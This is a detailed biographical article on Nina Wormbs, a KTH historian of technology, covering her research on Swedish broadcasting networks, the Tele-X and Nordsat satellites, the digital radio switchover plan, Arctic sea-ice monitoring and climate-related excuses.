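# Nina Wormbs, historian of technology at KTH: career, research and public commentary

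## From engineering physics to the history of broadcasting and satellites

Nina Wormbs (also Nina Cyrén Wormbs) is a Swedish historian of technology and a professor at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. Historians of technology study how people chose, built, used and understood technologies, and how those technologies affected society. A historian of the telephone, for example, uses circuit diagrams, the budget of the agency that laid the lines, subscribers' letters and laws on network ownership. Wormbs has studied radio, television and satellites in this way, and since 2008 the Arctic and climate change. She also writes for Swedish newspapers.

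Wormbs took a degree in engineering physics at KTH in 1994 and a doctorate in the history of technology in 2003, according to KTH's *Nina Wormb's new Fellow of the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences* (2022). In the intervening years she wrote a thesis for the licentiate, a Swedish research degree between a master's and a doctorate. She writes on her KTH profile page, *Nina Cyrén Wormbs*, that her engineering background has not kept her from "taking issue with technology".

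KTH's *Publications by Nina Wormbs*, drawn from the catalogue DiVA, lists her licentiate thesis, *Genom tråd och eter* ("Through Wire and Ether"), under 1997 and her doctoral thesis, *Who Loved Tele-X?* (in Swedish, *Vem älskade Tele-X?*), under 2003. The licentiate thesis deals with the network that Sweden built for its own radio and television, and the doctoral thesis with two Nordic satellite projects, one of which was never carried out.

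### Wires, masts and the weight of earlier choices

The subtitle of *Genom tråd och eter* translates as "the growth of the distribution network for radio and TV". Wormbs describes the thesis as a study of "techno-political decisions on distribution technologies" and of the consequences once they were in place. She used the large technological systems approach, which the American historian Thomas Hughes had developed in his work on electric power. This approach treats machines, organisations, laws and users as one system that grows and becomes hard to change.

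Swedish radio is a good example of this. A long-wave or medium-wave transmitter covers a wide area, but usable frequencies are few and countries have to share them. Wire radio sends the programme along telephone lines, so it needs no broadcast frequency, but it reaches only homes with a line. FM offers more channels and better sound, but its short range means it needs many masts, and listeners have to buy new sets.

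Suppose a state telecommunications agency has already put money into wire radio. Its technicians know wires, and its subscribers have paid for their connections. When listeners ask for a second programme, the wires look cheap because they are already there, while FM looks expensive because it means starting afresh. If the agency builds FM masts anyway, they can later hold television aerials, and television then tends to grow along the same routes. The other options are still allowed, but they have become more expensive, and the organisations that would have to pay for them have a stake in what exists.

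The Swedish debate over a second radio programme fits this pattern. The table of contents of UR's *Kampen om monopolet* (2021), a history of Swedish broadcasting, puts the second programme, FM and wire radio under one heading for the years before 1956. The second programme arrives "at last" only in the chapter on 1956–1960. What Swedes could hear depended on which network would carry it. A government inquiry in the archive of Riksdagen, the Swedish parliament, lists the later steps: television in the 1950s, a second channel in the 1960s, colour and regional broadcasts in the 1970s, cable and satellite in the 1980s and a third terrestrial channel in the 1990s. Unlike the others, cable and satellite could deliver television without the masts.

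Wormbs kept returning to this material. VIAF's international library record *Wormbs, Nina* lists an essay on Swedish wire radio from 1920 to 1970 whose title translates roughly as "Concern for listeners or agency self-interest?". An agency that runs a network can want both to serve remote households and to expand its network, and outsiders find it hard to tell the two motives apart. Her 1998 essay for the yearbook of the Swedish technical museum is titled "An elongated and sparsely populated country", a fair summary of the engineering problem. In a 2013 chapter she took the story from wire to satellite and wrote about the "affordances" of each technology, meaning what it makes easy or difficult for its users.

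The licentiate thesis was the third volume in a series on the history of Swedish broadcasting, according to the list of volumes in Höijer's *Det hörde vi allihop!* (1998). It also had readers outside the history of technology. Widman's *Review of Nina Wormbs. Genom tråd och eter* (1998) appeared in the film journal *Filmhäftet*.

### A satellite for Nordic culture or for Swedish industry

The systems approach works best for studying existing networks and is less useful for technology that nobody has built yet, such as television satellites in the Nordic countries in the 1970s. For her dissertation, Wormbs changed both her material and her method.

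Nordic politicians wanted to share television well before satellites could carry it. The Nordic Council, a forum of parliamentarians from the Nordic countries, discussed co-operation in the early 1950s, and a joint programme service, Nordvision, followed in 1959, as Kristian Hvidtfelt Nielsen recounts in *Kortere anmeldelser*, a Danish review of the dissertation. The idea of using a satellite may have come partly from a conversation on a plane. According to *Bevingat* (2010), a Swedish aerospace magazine, Lars Anderson of the Swedish Space Corporation, the state's space company, happened to sit next to Jan Stiernstedt on a flight to the French rocket base at Kourou in 1973 or 1974. An inquiry into Nordic television exchange was then planning for a ground-based network. By the end of the trip, Anderson had convinced Stiernstedt that satellites deserved a study.

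These discussions led to Nordsat, a project to send the Nordic countries' television channels directly to viewers throughout the region. Its purpose was cultural, and its supporters hoped that people would feel more Nordic if they watched each other's programmes. Foreningen Norden, an association for Nordic co-operation, fully supported the project, as did some who had other aims. Nordic Innovation lists Saab, Ericsson, Nokia, Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk and Christian Rovsing as members of an industrial group for Nordsat, and adds that many of these firms profited from the development work.

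Critics mainly complained that Nordsat would cost too much and would let in cheap American series, a danger known in the debate as the "Kojak effect" after the television detective. The Nordic Council meanwhile commissioned one inquiry after another. One round of studies, on culture, programmes, technology, law and economics, filled 2,000 pages before the Nordic Council of Ministers put forward a proposal in 1981.

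During this delay the Swedish Space Corporation started its own telecommunications satellite project, Tele-X. In *Who Loved Tele-X?* (2003), Wormbs shows that the company argued for the satellite mainly on grounds of industrial policy. *Rockets and Reindeer* (2008), a paper she wrote with her KTH colleague Sverker Sörlin, describes how the company took advantage of a deadlock over a new Swedish fighter aircraft in the late 1970s. If Saab's engineers had no aeroplane to build, they could build space technology, and the government proposed to triple industrially motivated space funding from its 1978 level.

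The other Nordic countries could see that Swedish industry stood to gain. Denmark left in 1982, and its prime minister, Anker Jørgensen, explained that Danish industry had too little interest in "the Swedish industrial project". According to Nordic Space's *The Dream About a Scandinavian Satellite Operator* (2014), Sweden and Norway set up a joint company the same year, Nordic Satellite AB, hoping to become a considerable force in satellite communication. Finland joined them in an agreement in 1983. The partners then quarrelled over where to put the control stations, and the Norwegians found the Swedish project leaders high-handed. Norway eventually withdrew too. Tele-X was launched from Kourou on 2 April 1989 as an entirely Swedish satellite and carried television and telecommunications until 1997.

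Nordsat was never launched. By the time Nordic politicians were ready to decide, in the late 1980s, commercial cable and satellite channels were already giving viewers plenty of television. The title of another essay in the library record, *Det blev en filmfond* ("It became a film fund"), suggests where some of the cultural ambition ended up.

Wormbs analysed this history using actor-network theory, which is associated with the sociologists Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law. The theory follows how people, organisations and objects form alliances that make a technology succeed or fail, without deciding beforehand which events belong to technology, politics or culture. For Tele-X, a halted fighter project matters as much as any property of the satellite, because it made Saab and the Swedish government allies. Their alliance also helps to explain why Tele-X survived the loss of Denmark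 and Norway. Its essential members were Swedish, whereas a satellite for Nordic community made little sense without the other Nordic countries.

The same interest led Wormbs to study conflicts. People seldom explain what a working technology is for, because its users think they already know, but in a dispute they have to. Jørgensen called Tele-X a Swedish industrial project, while critics of Nordsat saw it as a way to deliver American serials and its supporters saw it as a meeting place for neighbouring peoples. Historians of technology use the term "interpretive flexibility" for the way different groups see different things in the same object. This flexibility is greatest early in a technology's development, and Wormbs explains that she chose a period when satellite technology "was still rather open".

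In her dissertation, Wormbs asked how anyone carries out a large public project on new technology amid conflicts on all sides. She found that the flexibility was strong in both projects and that it divided the satellites' producers from their intended users. The sharpest example is the quarrel between the Swedish Space Corporation and the Nordic telecommunications administrations, which already ran networks on the ground. She also concluded that the conflicts did much to decide the outcome and that they revealed the power of emotional engagement in technological projects, which explains the "loved" in the title. Fredrik Nilsson (2004) took the word seriously in *Nya avhandlingar*, a review for a Swedish journal of cultural history, arguing that artefacts, like people, need care to come into being and survive, and that conflict arises when love goes unanswered or makes people blind.

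Because Wormbs selects conflicts as her material, she may be bound to find that they matter. Commercial television, for example, overtook Nordsat while committees were still deliberating, and it might have done so even if everybody had been on good terms. But Wormbs includes the slowness of the Nordic Council in her account, and the quarrels helped slow the process.

The two reviewers disagreed about how easy the book is to follow. Nilsson, who did not consider himself a natural reader of the history of technology, thought it well organised enough to guide him through a "sea" of technology and personal names. He valued it most for taking apart the oppositions between culture and technology and between technology and politics. Nielsen sometimes lost track of the actors. He thought that Wormbs's approach of following them closely, and refusing to impose explanations they could not have known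 at the time, made the history livelier and more realistic but also harder to follow.

Nielsen's other objection concerned the theory. In his book on Aramis, an abandoned French transport system, Latour had treated the technology itself as something that acts in history. Nielsen thought Wormbs had written a "soft" version, closer to traditional sociological history, in which people negotiate about a satellite that seldom affects the negotiations. He made an exception for transmission power and reception, which she shows to have been central. This exception is important because a stronger signal lets a household use a smaller dish, and so affects how far viewers can do without an operator on the ground. Wormbs later wrote that she had applied actor-network theory "methodologically", which was uncommon at the time. This partly answers Nielsen, because a historian can use the theory to decide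 whom and what to follow without taking a view on whether objects can act. She returned to the theory in 2008 with a chapter on its dangers and merits, again using Swedish space policy as the case.

### Swedish space history, with the participants

Wormbs got to know a small world of engineers, civil servants and company directors well through her dissertation, and she went on to write its wider history. In 2006 she interviewed Fredrik Engström for the European Space Agency (ESA). Engström had led the Swedish Space Corporation from 1972 to 1985 (ESA, *Engström on Sweden in space*, 2007). Wormbs and Källstrand's *A Short History of Swedish Space Activities* (2007), a 64-page report in ESA's series of national space histories, divides the story into establishment (1957–72), professionalisation (1972–89) and a "mature steady-state" from 1989. One section, headed "A 'large technological system'?",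 returns to the approach of her licentiate thesis.

Sörlin and Wormbs argue that space never became a Swedish industry like electric power or military aircraft, where the state was a steady customer and a private firm developed what it ordered. Space instruments were mostly single items with hardly any market. The state's money bought expertise, which firms such as Saab, Ericsson and Volvo Aero used in their other products. Sörlin and Wormbs also correct the official picture of a purely civilian history. In 1960, the US Air Force supplied 55 per cent of the funds of the geophysical institute in Kiruna, in the far north. The northern landscape where Swedish researchers fired their first rockets was "empty" only from the viewpoint of Stockholm, since Sami reindeer herders and settlers lived there.

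The next project began in June 2014, when Lennart Lübeck, a former head of the Swedish Space Corporation, e-mailed Wormbs on behalf of a group of space professionals interested in history. According to KTH's final report, *Lärdomar av "50 år i rymden"*, which Wormbs signed in October 2018, the Swedish National Space Board granted one million kronor of a budget of 1.65 million, and the innovation agency Vinnova added half a million. Swedish industry was "not particularly interested", and the only company to contribute was the Swedish Space Corporation, with 50,000 kronor. Wormbs led the work, which she dates to 2017–2019, with the researchers Johan Gärdebo and Martin Emanuel.

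They held five witness seminars, recorded conversations in which people who took part in the same events recall them together. The report also lists 21 interviewees, a group interview with four people from the defence research agency FOA, and about a dozen written recollections. The material went to the technical museum in Stockholm for others to use. Wormbs's taste for conflicts shows in the choice of subjects. One seminar covered satellite radar, and a strong reason for choosing it was that the Swedish Space Corporation had not favoured that technology.

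At the last seminar, in January 2018, participants repeatedly discussed whether Sweden had ever had a space policy. In *Politiken kring svensk rymdverksamhet*, Emanuel, Gärdebo and Wormbs (2018) use a phrase from the discussion, "management by opportunities", to summarise the prevailing practice, in which space projects won support for what they might do for research, industry, foreign relations or the Kiruna region. Tele-X, which appealed to Saab's engineers at a time when they were idle, fits this description well. However, these are the memories of people who mostly succeeded, and they may make past decisions look shrewder than they were.

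Wormbs had wanted a seminar on how knowledge moved between military and civilian projects, but the people from the defence side would not take part in a public recorded conversation. The interviews confirmed that such transfers took place but did not establish how. She notes that her reflections in the report rest on documentation, not research. One of them concerns a conflict similar to the Nordsat quarrel. Sweden's mapping agency surveyed the country from aeroplanes, and satellites that could photograph the ground threatened its way of working, much as television satellites had challenged the telecommunications administrations. Civilian users concentrated on these optical images, which helped to push FOA's researchers towards radar, and radar brought military and civilian scientists together to study sea ice.

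## Digital television, digital radio and the belief that going digital is unavoidable

After her doctorate, Wormbs moved from studying masts and satellites to studying the frequencies that every wireless broadcaster needs. The Swedish Research Council gave her a grant in 2005 for a project that ran from 2006 to 2009. Earlier writers, and sometimes engineers, had treated frequency allocation as a purely technical matter. According to KTH's project page, *Behind a veil of technology*, Wormbs expected to find it "very political indeed".

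### How broadcasters came to share the airwaves

A listener finds a station by tuning a receiver to the station's frequency. If two nearby stations use the same or neighbouring frequencies, they interfere and the listener hears neither properly. When a station stops transmitting, another can use its frequency, but a region has room for only so many stations at once. In the early 1920s, European broadcasters crowded into wavelengths of 300 to 500 metres, or roughly 600 to 1,000 kilohertz. If each station needs 10 kilohertz to itself, that band holds about forty. Some radio waves also travel far across borders.

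People at the time spoke of "chaos in the ether". Wormbs (2011) compares it in *Technology-dependent commons* to a cocktail party where the guests raise their voices as the room fills. States had held radio conferences since 1903, but their rules had little bearing on broadcasting, so the broadcasters organised themselves. Maurice Rambert, a Swiss enthusiast who had gone on air in October 1922, proposed an international meeting, which took place in Geneva in April 1924. A year later, companies from ten European countries founded the International Broadcasting Union, and a system for allocating frequencies to nations followed. Lommers explains in *Who owns the airwaves?* that the International Telegraph Union later wrote the broadcasters' arrangements into plans that governments agreed on.

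Wormbs used this episode to test a theory by the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who had studied communities that share pasture, forests or irrigation water without ruining them. Ostrom identified eight principles behind arrangements that last. For example, the resource and its users have clear boundaries, users can help change the rules, and someone accountable to the users watches for cheating. Wormbs found that the European frequency system fitted all eight principles.

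The system fits least well with the principle that rule-breakers should face sanctions. In *Technology-dependent commons*, the editorial that accompanied Wormbs's article, Berge and Kranakis (2011) point out that the system had no formal penalties. It relied on the engineers' concern for their reputations, and they knew each other well enough for shame to work. Berge and Kranakis doubt that this would carry over easily to a worldwide resource with deeply opposed users.

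Wormbs adds a role for technology, which Ostrom's principles leave out. More stable transmitters interfered less with their neighbours, so broadcasters could use the spectrum more intensively, and monitoring equipment could identify those that strayed from their assigned frequencies. The amount of usable spectrum thus depends partly on what engineers build, and Wormbs calls the spectrum a "scientifically and technologically constructed resource". She also notes that European states did not sell frequencies on a market for most of the twentieth century. By the time she was writing, they often did, and digital broadcasting gave them more to sell because it fits several channels into the space of one analogue channel.

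### Three essays on a "natural" change

Wormbs wrote three Swedish essays about how people talk and think about such changes. "Ett naturligt teknikskifte?" ("A natural change of technology?", 2006) uses the example of terrestrial television, which is broadcast from masts on the ground. "Kunde vi ha legat före?" ("Could we have been ahead?") appeared in 2007 in the book *Unexpected Futures*. "Det digitala imperativet" ("The digital imperative") appeared in 2010 in *Efter The Pirate Bay*, an anthology named after the Swedish file-sharing site. In *Digital Materiality*, Wormbs (2022) restates the main points of all three.

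She takes from the 2006 essay a point about the word "generation", which telecom companies use when they number their mobile networks 3G, 4G and 5G. The word brings evolution to mind, as if each network followed the last without anyone deciding that it should. But before a new network can open, engineers have to agree on a standard and a regulator has to assign frequencies, and somebody eventually decides to turn the old network off. Each of these decisions has winners and losers, who are easy to overlook if 5G simply comes after 4G.

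If technology develops along a single path, a government can work out what it should do next by projecting that path forward. It can choose only how fast to move, and a quick country may even "get ahead of history". Wormbs credits this point to the 2007 essay, whose title question makes sense only if everyone is following the same path.

Wormbs uses the term "digital imperative" for the belief that digital development demands action from politicians and business leaders. She writes that few politicians oppose digitalisation because those who do will be called reactionary. As an example of the result, she gives the phrase "digital cultural policy", which she takes to mean only that the policy should be better and more modern than the old one. The image of digital technology as clean, exact and economical strengthens the belief. That image is partly accurate, since digital television gives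 a sharp picture and saves bandwidth, though the saving lasts only until someone uses the spare capacity.

Sweden's switch to digital television needed government loans and a switch-off date, so it was not a natural development in any ordinary sense. Swedish homes had given up analogue television by 2007, according to the news site The Local. Viewers whose old sets still worked had no obvious reason to want this, but other people did. Maria Michalis, writing in the *International Journal of Digital Television*, names the release of attractive frequencies for other uses, notably wireless services, as a principal incentive for the move to digital. While the masts were sending both signals, loans from the Swedish National Debt Office covered the extra cost. Wormbs later proposed copying this model for radio in Digitalradiosamordningen's *Från analog till digital marksänd radio* (2014).

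One could still call the switch unavoidable on the grounds that the gains were so large that every government would have made it eventually. Television alone cannot settle this, because so many countries did switch. Radio is the better test because it also had a digital standard, but few people were waiting for its old frequencies.

### A plan to switch off FM

Wormbs also served on the Swedish Broadcasting Commission in 2006–2007 and 2010–2012. The commission reviews whether programmes already broadcast have followed the rules. KTH's *Publications by Nina Cyrén Wormbs* includes a 2011 chapter, subtitled "Treading Lightly", on how Sweden screened public broadcasters' new services in advance.

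In July 2013, the centre-right government's culture minister, Lena Adelsohn Liljeroth, appointed Wormbs to plan the move of Swedish radio from FM to digital transmission. The Swedish Ministry of Culture's *Roadmap to Digitalize Terrestrial Radio in Sweden* (2014) describes the task as proposing "how to digitalize terrestrial radio, not why". The government had already named 2022 as the year FM would end. Wormbs worked with one secretary, the broadcasting authority and the radio companies. She handed over the plan on 1 December 2014, according to KTH's *Nina Wormbs hands over report about digitalisaton of Swedish radio* (2014). By then, the Social Democrats and Greens were in office and Alice Bah Kuhnke was culture minister.

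The plan used DAB+, a digital radio standard that would give commercial companies room for 30 channels across the country. In many places, listeners then had only six channels in all. The public broadcaster, Sveriges Radio, and the commercial companies were to launch together in 2016, once their signals reached 70 per cent of the population. Sveriges Radio would then extend its coverage to 90 per cent in 2018, 95 per cent in 2019 and 99.8 per cent in 2020, the same as FM.

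In 2020 the government would check four conditions. Sveriges Radio's digital signal had to match FM in coverage and meet strict emergency requirements, half of all radio listeners had to use a digital platform every day, the digital channels had to offer more than FM did, and drivers needed a reasonable way to convert their car radios. If all four were met, FM would close in 2022. Failure to meet them could delay the closure until 2024 at the latest, but not cancel it. Wormbs proposed a review of the conditions in 2018, because listening habits might change. Community radio, which non-profit associations run on small budgets, could stay on FM.

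Sveriges Radio estimated that digital transmission would cost 100 million kronor a year to run, and that new technology and extra programmes would cost another 100 million. It could cover half the cost of the technology and programmes itself, and Wormbs supported its request for the other 50 million a year in public funding. Loans would cover the years of broadcasting on both FM and digital, and Sveriges Radio would repay them after the FM switch-off with its savings from the cheaper digital network. Commercial companies whose FM licences were due to expire in 2018 could keep them without paying fees if they also broadcast digitally, so the state would lose that income.

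Listeners would bear a large part of the cost. Wormbs estimated that they would scrap up to 10 million FM receivers early and that about 3.5 million vehicles would need new equipment. If people handed in all the old radios in one year, Sweden's electronic waste would grow by just over 3 per cent that year. She weighed this against the lower energy use of digital transmitters and receivers.

### What Wormbs wrote about the choice

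Four years after her essay on the digital imperative, Wormbs gave a minister a timetable for going digital. Her instructions did not require her to defend the idea, but she had noticed during the work that many people did not know why Sweden should do it, so she wrote a short chapter to explain. The chapter does not mention her essays, but it does treat the switch as a choice. She writes that "it is possible" to leave radio on the FM band, where it has been since the 1950s, or to let it develop digitally on the internet alone. She then argues that doing nothing carries technical, economic and social risks, and in the long run perhaps democratic ones.

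Her first argument was that the FM band had no space left. Sveriges Radio had no more channels on it than in the 1980s, and two companies dominated commercial radio. She also thought a society should have several partly overlapping communication networks, and her article in *Dagens Nyheter* that year was titled "We need diversity in information systems" ("Vi behöver mångfald i informationssystemen"). Many people at the time wanted mobile broadband, together with fibre and cable, to be the basic infrastructure for everything, but mobile networks had gaps in coverage and could not reach everybody under heavy load. A broadcast transmitter serves any number of listeners at once, they need no subscription, and nobody records what they listen to. She even imagined a national set of non-commercial channels run by churches, political parties, sports clubs and adult-education associations.

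This is quite different from the belief that digital is better because it is digital, but other passages come closer to that belief. Wormbs calls radio a backbone of "a modern information society" and says it is high time to invest in it. She answered those who found it risky to rebuild radio while everything else was changing by saying that, on that argument, nobody could ever change anything. That is a fair reply to general caution, but it does not show that this particular change was worth the cost.

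### The auditors and the minister

The National Audit Office, Riksrevisionen, had been examining digital radio since May 2014. *Yttrande över betänkandet Från Analog till digital marksänd radio* (2015), its formal reply to Wormbs's plan, announced the report, which was published on 14 April 2015. The report's title translates as "Digital radio – why and for whom", a question the government had left out of Wormbs's instructions. According to RadioToday's *National Audit devastating for DAB in Sweden*, the auditors concluded that the switch would probably not pay off for society even after 50 years. They agreed that Sweden needed a broadcast network independent of the internet and mobile broadband, but found that FM already was one.

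This is a strong objection to Wormbs's case for a robust separate network. It is weaker against her point about the shortage of channels, since FM could not grow. The auditors also compared the frequency bands. The FM band would have no other use after the switch, which Wormbs acknowledged was true for the time being, but the band that digital radio would occupy might become valuable for television. Frequency use was therefore a reason not to switch radio to digital, although freed frequencies had been a reason to switch television.

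Wormbs had reported that the industry was united, which was one of the government's three requirements for starting a switch, but the commercial companies turned out to disagree about parts of the plan. Sveriges Radio noted in its consultation response that the previous government had already judged the advantages of digital radio to favour a switch. The Social Democrats had argued before they took office that digital radio would be too expensive.

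The government rejected the plan in 2015. According to media.info's *Swedish government says no to DAB switchover*, Bah Kuhnke thought there was too much uncertainty. She pointed to the commercial companies' disagreement and to the ten million radios that would in practice become useless. She also did not find FM and internet radio together so lacking "as to motivate a switchover". Norway went ahead with a scheme much like the Swedish one.

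Norway and Sweden made different decisions about the same technology, which is good evidence for the 2006 essay, since a natural development would hardly differ between neighbouring countries. Sweden's decision fits the 2010 essay less well. A minister openly rejected a digital reform on grounds of cost and usefulness, so politicians could resist the pressure Wormbs had described, at least when auditors gave them figures to support their case. According to Mediemyndigheten's *En långsiktig kommersiell radioverksamhet* (2023), a survey by the Swedish media authority, the government still wanted to follow digital radio abroad in case the question came up again. Wormbs returned to the digital imperative in her 2022 essay but did not discuss the radio plan there.

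## Satellite images, Arctic sea ice and the reasons people give for not acting on climate change

By 2013, when Wormbs began planning the end of FM radio, she had spent five years moving into what her KTH profile page calls environmental history and climate studies. Environmental historians study how people have used, changed and understood nature. Her new subject was close to her old one, because she went from studying television satellites to studying remote sensing, which means measuring the Earth from a distance, here mainly from satellites.

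She also chaired KTH's Division of History of Science, Technology and Environment from 2010 to 2016, according to the Rachel Carson Center, an environmental research institute in Munich where she later held a fellowship. In 2011 a donation enabled her and Sverker Sörlin to found the KTH Environmental Humanities Laboratory, a base for historians and other humanities scholars who study environmental problems. Humanities projects on climate, environment and energy have since received more than a quarter of a billion kronor in outside funding, according to KTH's *Humanities important in a world of climate change* (2025). A 2012 grant from the Swedish Research Council let Wormbs study remote sensing with her colleagues Sabine Höhler and Johan Gärdebo.

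### How satellites produce a sea-ice minimum

Arctic sea ice shrinks to its smallest area of the year, called the sea-ice minimum, in September. In *Satellite Sublime*, the outline of a planned book, Wormbs explains why long-term change in the ice is hard to detect. The ice grows and shrinks so much every year that this can mask a trend. At its largest, it covers about 15 million square kilometres, as much as Canada and half of China together. Much of it also drifts through waters too dangerous for people to survey in person.

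The best-known figures come from the National Snow and Ice Data Center in the United States. They are based on readings from a radiometer, a satellite instrument that records the faint microwaves every surface gives off. Unlike an ordinary camera, it works in darkness and through most cloud. Sea ice gives off more microwaves than open water, so it produces a higher reading.

The next step is to convert the readings into ice concentration, the share of a patch of sea that ice covers. Suppose open water gives a reading of 100 and solid ice a reading of 240. Ice then covers about half of a patch with a reading of 170, because (170 − 100) / (240 − 100) = 0.5. Actual methods combine several microwave frequencies, because wind, thin new ice and moisture in the air disturb the signal. Concentration is hardest to measure in summer, when pools of meltwater on the ice give readings similar to those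 of open water.

The centre divides the Arctic into squares of roughly 25 by 25 kilometres and counts a square as ice if ice covers at least 15 per cent of it. The total area of the squares counted as ice is called the extent. A square with 16 per cent ice cover adds all of its 625 square kilometres to the extent, although it holds only 100 square kilometres of ice, while a square with 14 per cent adds nothing. The satellites cannot observe a small circle around the North Pole, and the centre assumes that ice covers it.

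The centre adds up the squares to get each day's extent, then averages five days to smooth out errors and passing weather. When the figure has risen for a while in September, staff announce the lowest value as the year's minimum. They publish it with a map of white ice on blue sea, a line showing where the ice edge used to lie at that time of year, and a graph of earlier years. A "record low" is the lowest extent since the continuous satellite series began in the late 1970s.

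### The minimum as news

*Eyes on the Ice* (2013), Wormbs's chapter in *Media and the Politics of Arctic Climate Change*, deals with how scientists observe, calculate and communicate Arctic sea ice minima, and what that might mean. She edited the book with Miyase Christensen and Annika E. Nilsson. It came out the year after the minimum fell to about 3.4 million square kilometres, well below the previous record, set in 2007.

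The satellites, which Wormbs calls "our witnesses", provide comparable figures over decades and let the public see the loss of sea ice. She writes in her book outline that climate models and carbon dioxide concentrations are hard to picture, but that with satellite monitoring "we can actually see the ice as it disappears".

However, the September map looks like a photograph but shows only which squares passed the 15 per cent mark, a threshold few newspaper readers will know about. The extent also leaves out thickness, so a square of thin ice from last winter counts as much as one of thick ice that has survived several summers. Journalists also cover the yearly minimum mainly when it breaks a record. In 2013 the minimum was back up to about 5.1 million square kilometres, and some newspapers reported a recovery, although the ice was still far short of its 1980s extent.

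Much human judgement also goes into the figures before they reach a newsroom. For *Relational agility*, Vardy (2020) followed scientists and communications specialists at the American data centre as they turned almost live measurements into images and analyses, and describes them making scientific judgements together. These judgements do not make the decline doubtful. A threshold of 30 per cent, for example, would lower the figure for every year, but the long downward trend would remain. Still, a reader who takes the map for a snapshot will struggle to answer someone who points out that people chose the threshold.

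Wormbs and Christensen also compared how Swedish media framed the UN climate summits in Copenhagen in 2009 and Paris in 2015. Their paper's title describes the change as "from Failure to Cooperation and Hope".

### How nature becomes "the environment"

Sörlin and Wormbs built a more general theory out of cases like this in "Environing Technologies", a 2018 article in *History and Technology*. Environing technologies are those through which people shape nature and come to know it as "the environment". Cornford (2023), in *Inverting resolution*, quotes their definition of environing: "the process through which humankind impacts nature to form environment". On this view, measuring nature is a way of intervening in it, because a weather model or a satellite changes what people know about nature, and so what they can worry about, protect or exploit. Historians had already written a great deal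 about technologies that change the land itself, such as ploughs and dams, and Sörlin and Wormbs wanted to add those that change what people know about it.

Before satellites measured Arctic sea ice, hunters knew the ice in their own district and ships' captains knew where its edge usually lay along their routes, but nobody knew how much ice the whole Arctic had on a given day. The radiometer, the grid and the threshold let scientists measure all that ice as one thing with a size, a history and a rate of loss. Scientists can now compare the measurements with climate models, and diplomats can cite them in negotiations. Shipping companies can also use them to plan routes through water that used to be frozen, and their ships then physically change the Arctic.

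The theory is so broad that if ploughs, weather models and satellites all count, it is hard to think of a technology that does not. The concept therefore works better as a question to ask about technologies than as a way of classifying them, and other scholars have found it useful in that way. Cornford applies it to the physical effects of Earth observation, which itself harms the environment. He also discusses the view that pictures from above make people feel they have mastered nature. He notes that this would be deeply ironic, because climate scientists draw the opposite lesson from the same data. This is a problem for Wormbs's hope that satellites can serve as witnesses, since the same image might alarm one viewer and reassure another. Adam Wickberg and Johan Gärdebo have since edited a book that takes the idea into media studies. *Environing Media*, a review of the book in Leonardo,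 credits Sörlin and Wormbs with the earlier work.

### Measuring the ice and advising the people

Figures on sea ice often reach governments through assessments, reports in which experts review the research on a subject for decision-makers. Wormbs has argued that there is a mismatch in Arctic assessments, because the experts monitor and assess nature with the methods of natural science but often end with advice about society. She wrote about this in a 2015 chapter, "The Assessed Arctic: How Monitoring Can be Silently Normative", and again with Sörlin in 2017.

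Suppose experts measure the frozen ground under an Arctic village for ten years, find that it is thawing and recommend that the village move. Their measurements do not show whether the villagers want to leave, who should pay, or whether a government should cut emissions instead. Those are political questions, but after several hundred pages of measurements, readers can mistake the experts' answers for findings. Wormbs's point that advice about society needs research about society holds even if governments ask for advice and experts can hardly stop at the data. It also fits the practice of the Arctic Council, the forum of the eight Arctic states, which has commissioned work on people's lives, such as the *Arctic Human Development Report* of 2004.

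Historians can contribute here by showing that people have planned the Arctic's future many times before, and Wormbs edited *Competing Arctic Futures* (2018) to do this. The bookseller Bokus lists chapters on energy in northern Canada from 1921, Soviet fisheries in the 1930s, political visions of the Sami as a reindeer-herding people, and new towns in the Soviet far north in the 1960s. In his conclusion, Sörlin challenges "reductionist" ideas of a "New North". If planners have imagined so many Arctics, the one with open shipping lanes and new oil fields is also only a proposal. Wormbs had made a similar point about digital television. Mia Bennett, reviewing the book in *The Polar Journal*, read it as a call for academics to tell stories that could help bring fairer outcomes.

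Between 2018 and 2022, Wormbs led the environmental part of an EU-funded project on science diplomacy, the use of scientific co-operation in relations between states. She has also sat on the advisory committee of the Swedish Polar Research Secretariat.

### Excuses from people who know better

Her next project started from the observation that most Swedes already accepted what scientists said about climate change. In *Grounded*, Wolrath Söderberg and Wormbs (2019) put climate sceptics at about 2 per cent of the Swedish population. A later figure from the polling company YouGov was about 8 per cent. Yet Swedish emissions were relatively high and not falling. From 2019, Wormbs and Maria Wolrath Söderberg, a scholar of rhetoric at Södertörn University, studied how well-informed people justify not acting on what they know. The research foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond funded the work.

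In the late spring of 2019, they circulated a survey on social media for people who considered their values sustainable. They asked respondents whether they had ever acted against their knowledge or intentions and, if so, how they had reasoned with themselves to feel better. Psychologists call the discomfort of such situations cognitive dissonance. The researchers searched the answers for topoi, a term from Aristotle for patterns of reasoning that people in a culture recognise and reuse.

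Their article *Internal Deliberation Defending Climate-Harmful Behavior* (2022) covers the accounts of 399 people. It distinguishes at least four ways of making an action acceptable to oneself: rationalization, legitimization, justification and imploration, or pleading. Many of the arguments are enthymemes, arguments that leave a premise unstated. Someone who says "I am a vegetarian, so I can fly" assumes that everyone has an emissions quota and that the diet saves about as much as the flight emits.

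This budget reasoning was the most common kind. *I Still Do a Lot of Good* (Wormbs, 2023) takes its title from a respondent who mentioned cycling to work. Wormbs objects that people count good and bad deeds when they should count kilograms of carbon dioxide. A return flight from Stockholm to New York has a climate impact of 1,643 kilograms, about a fifth of what an average Swede causes in a year. Giving up meat saves between 100 and 1,000 kilograms a year, depending on how much someone ate before. Making up for the flight therefore takes about twenty months to sixteen years of vegetarian food.

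By the same figures, someone who used to eat a lot of meat could make up for a return flight to Lisbon, at 777 kilograms, in under a year. So the reasoning is sometimes correct, and Wormbs aims her objection mainly at people who fly more than twice a year. More generally, Swedes' emissions are already too high, and swapping one emission for another doesn't reduce the total. Wolrath Söderberg and Wormbs cite a limit of 3 to 4 tonnes per person in 2030 if the world is to meet the Paris Agreement, and the average Swede was at about 8. Some people also count a purchase as a saving. Buying an organic T-shirt may make sense for someone who needs one, but buying five only adds emissions.

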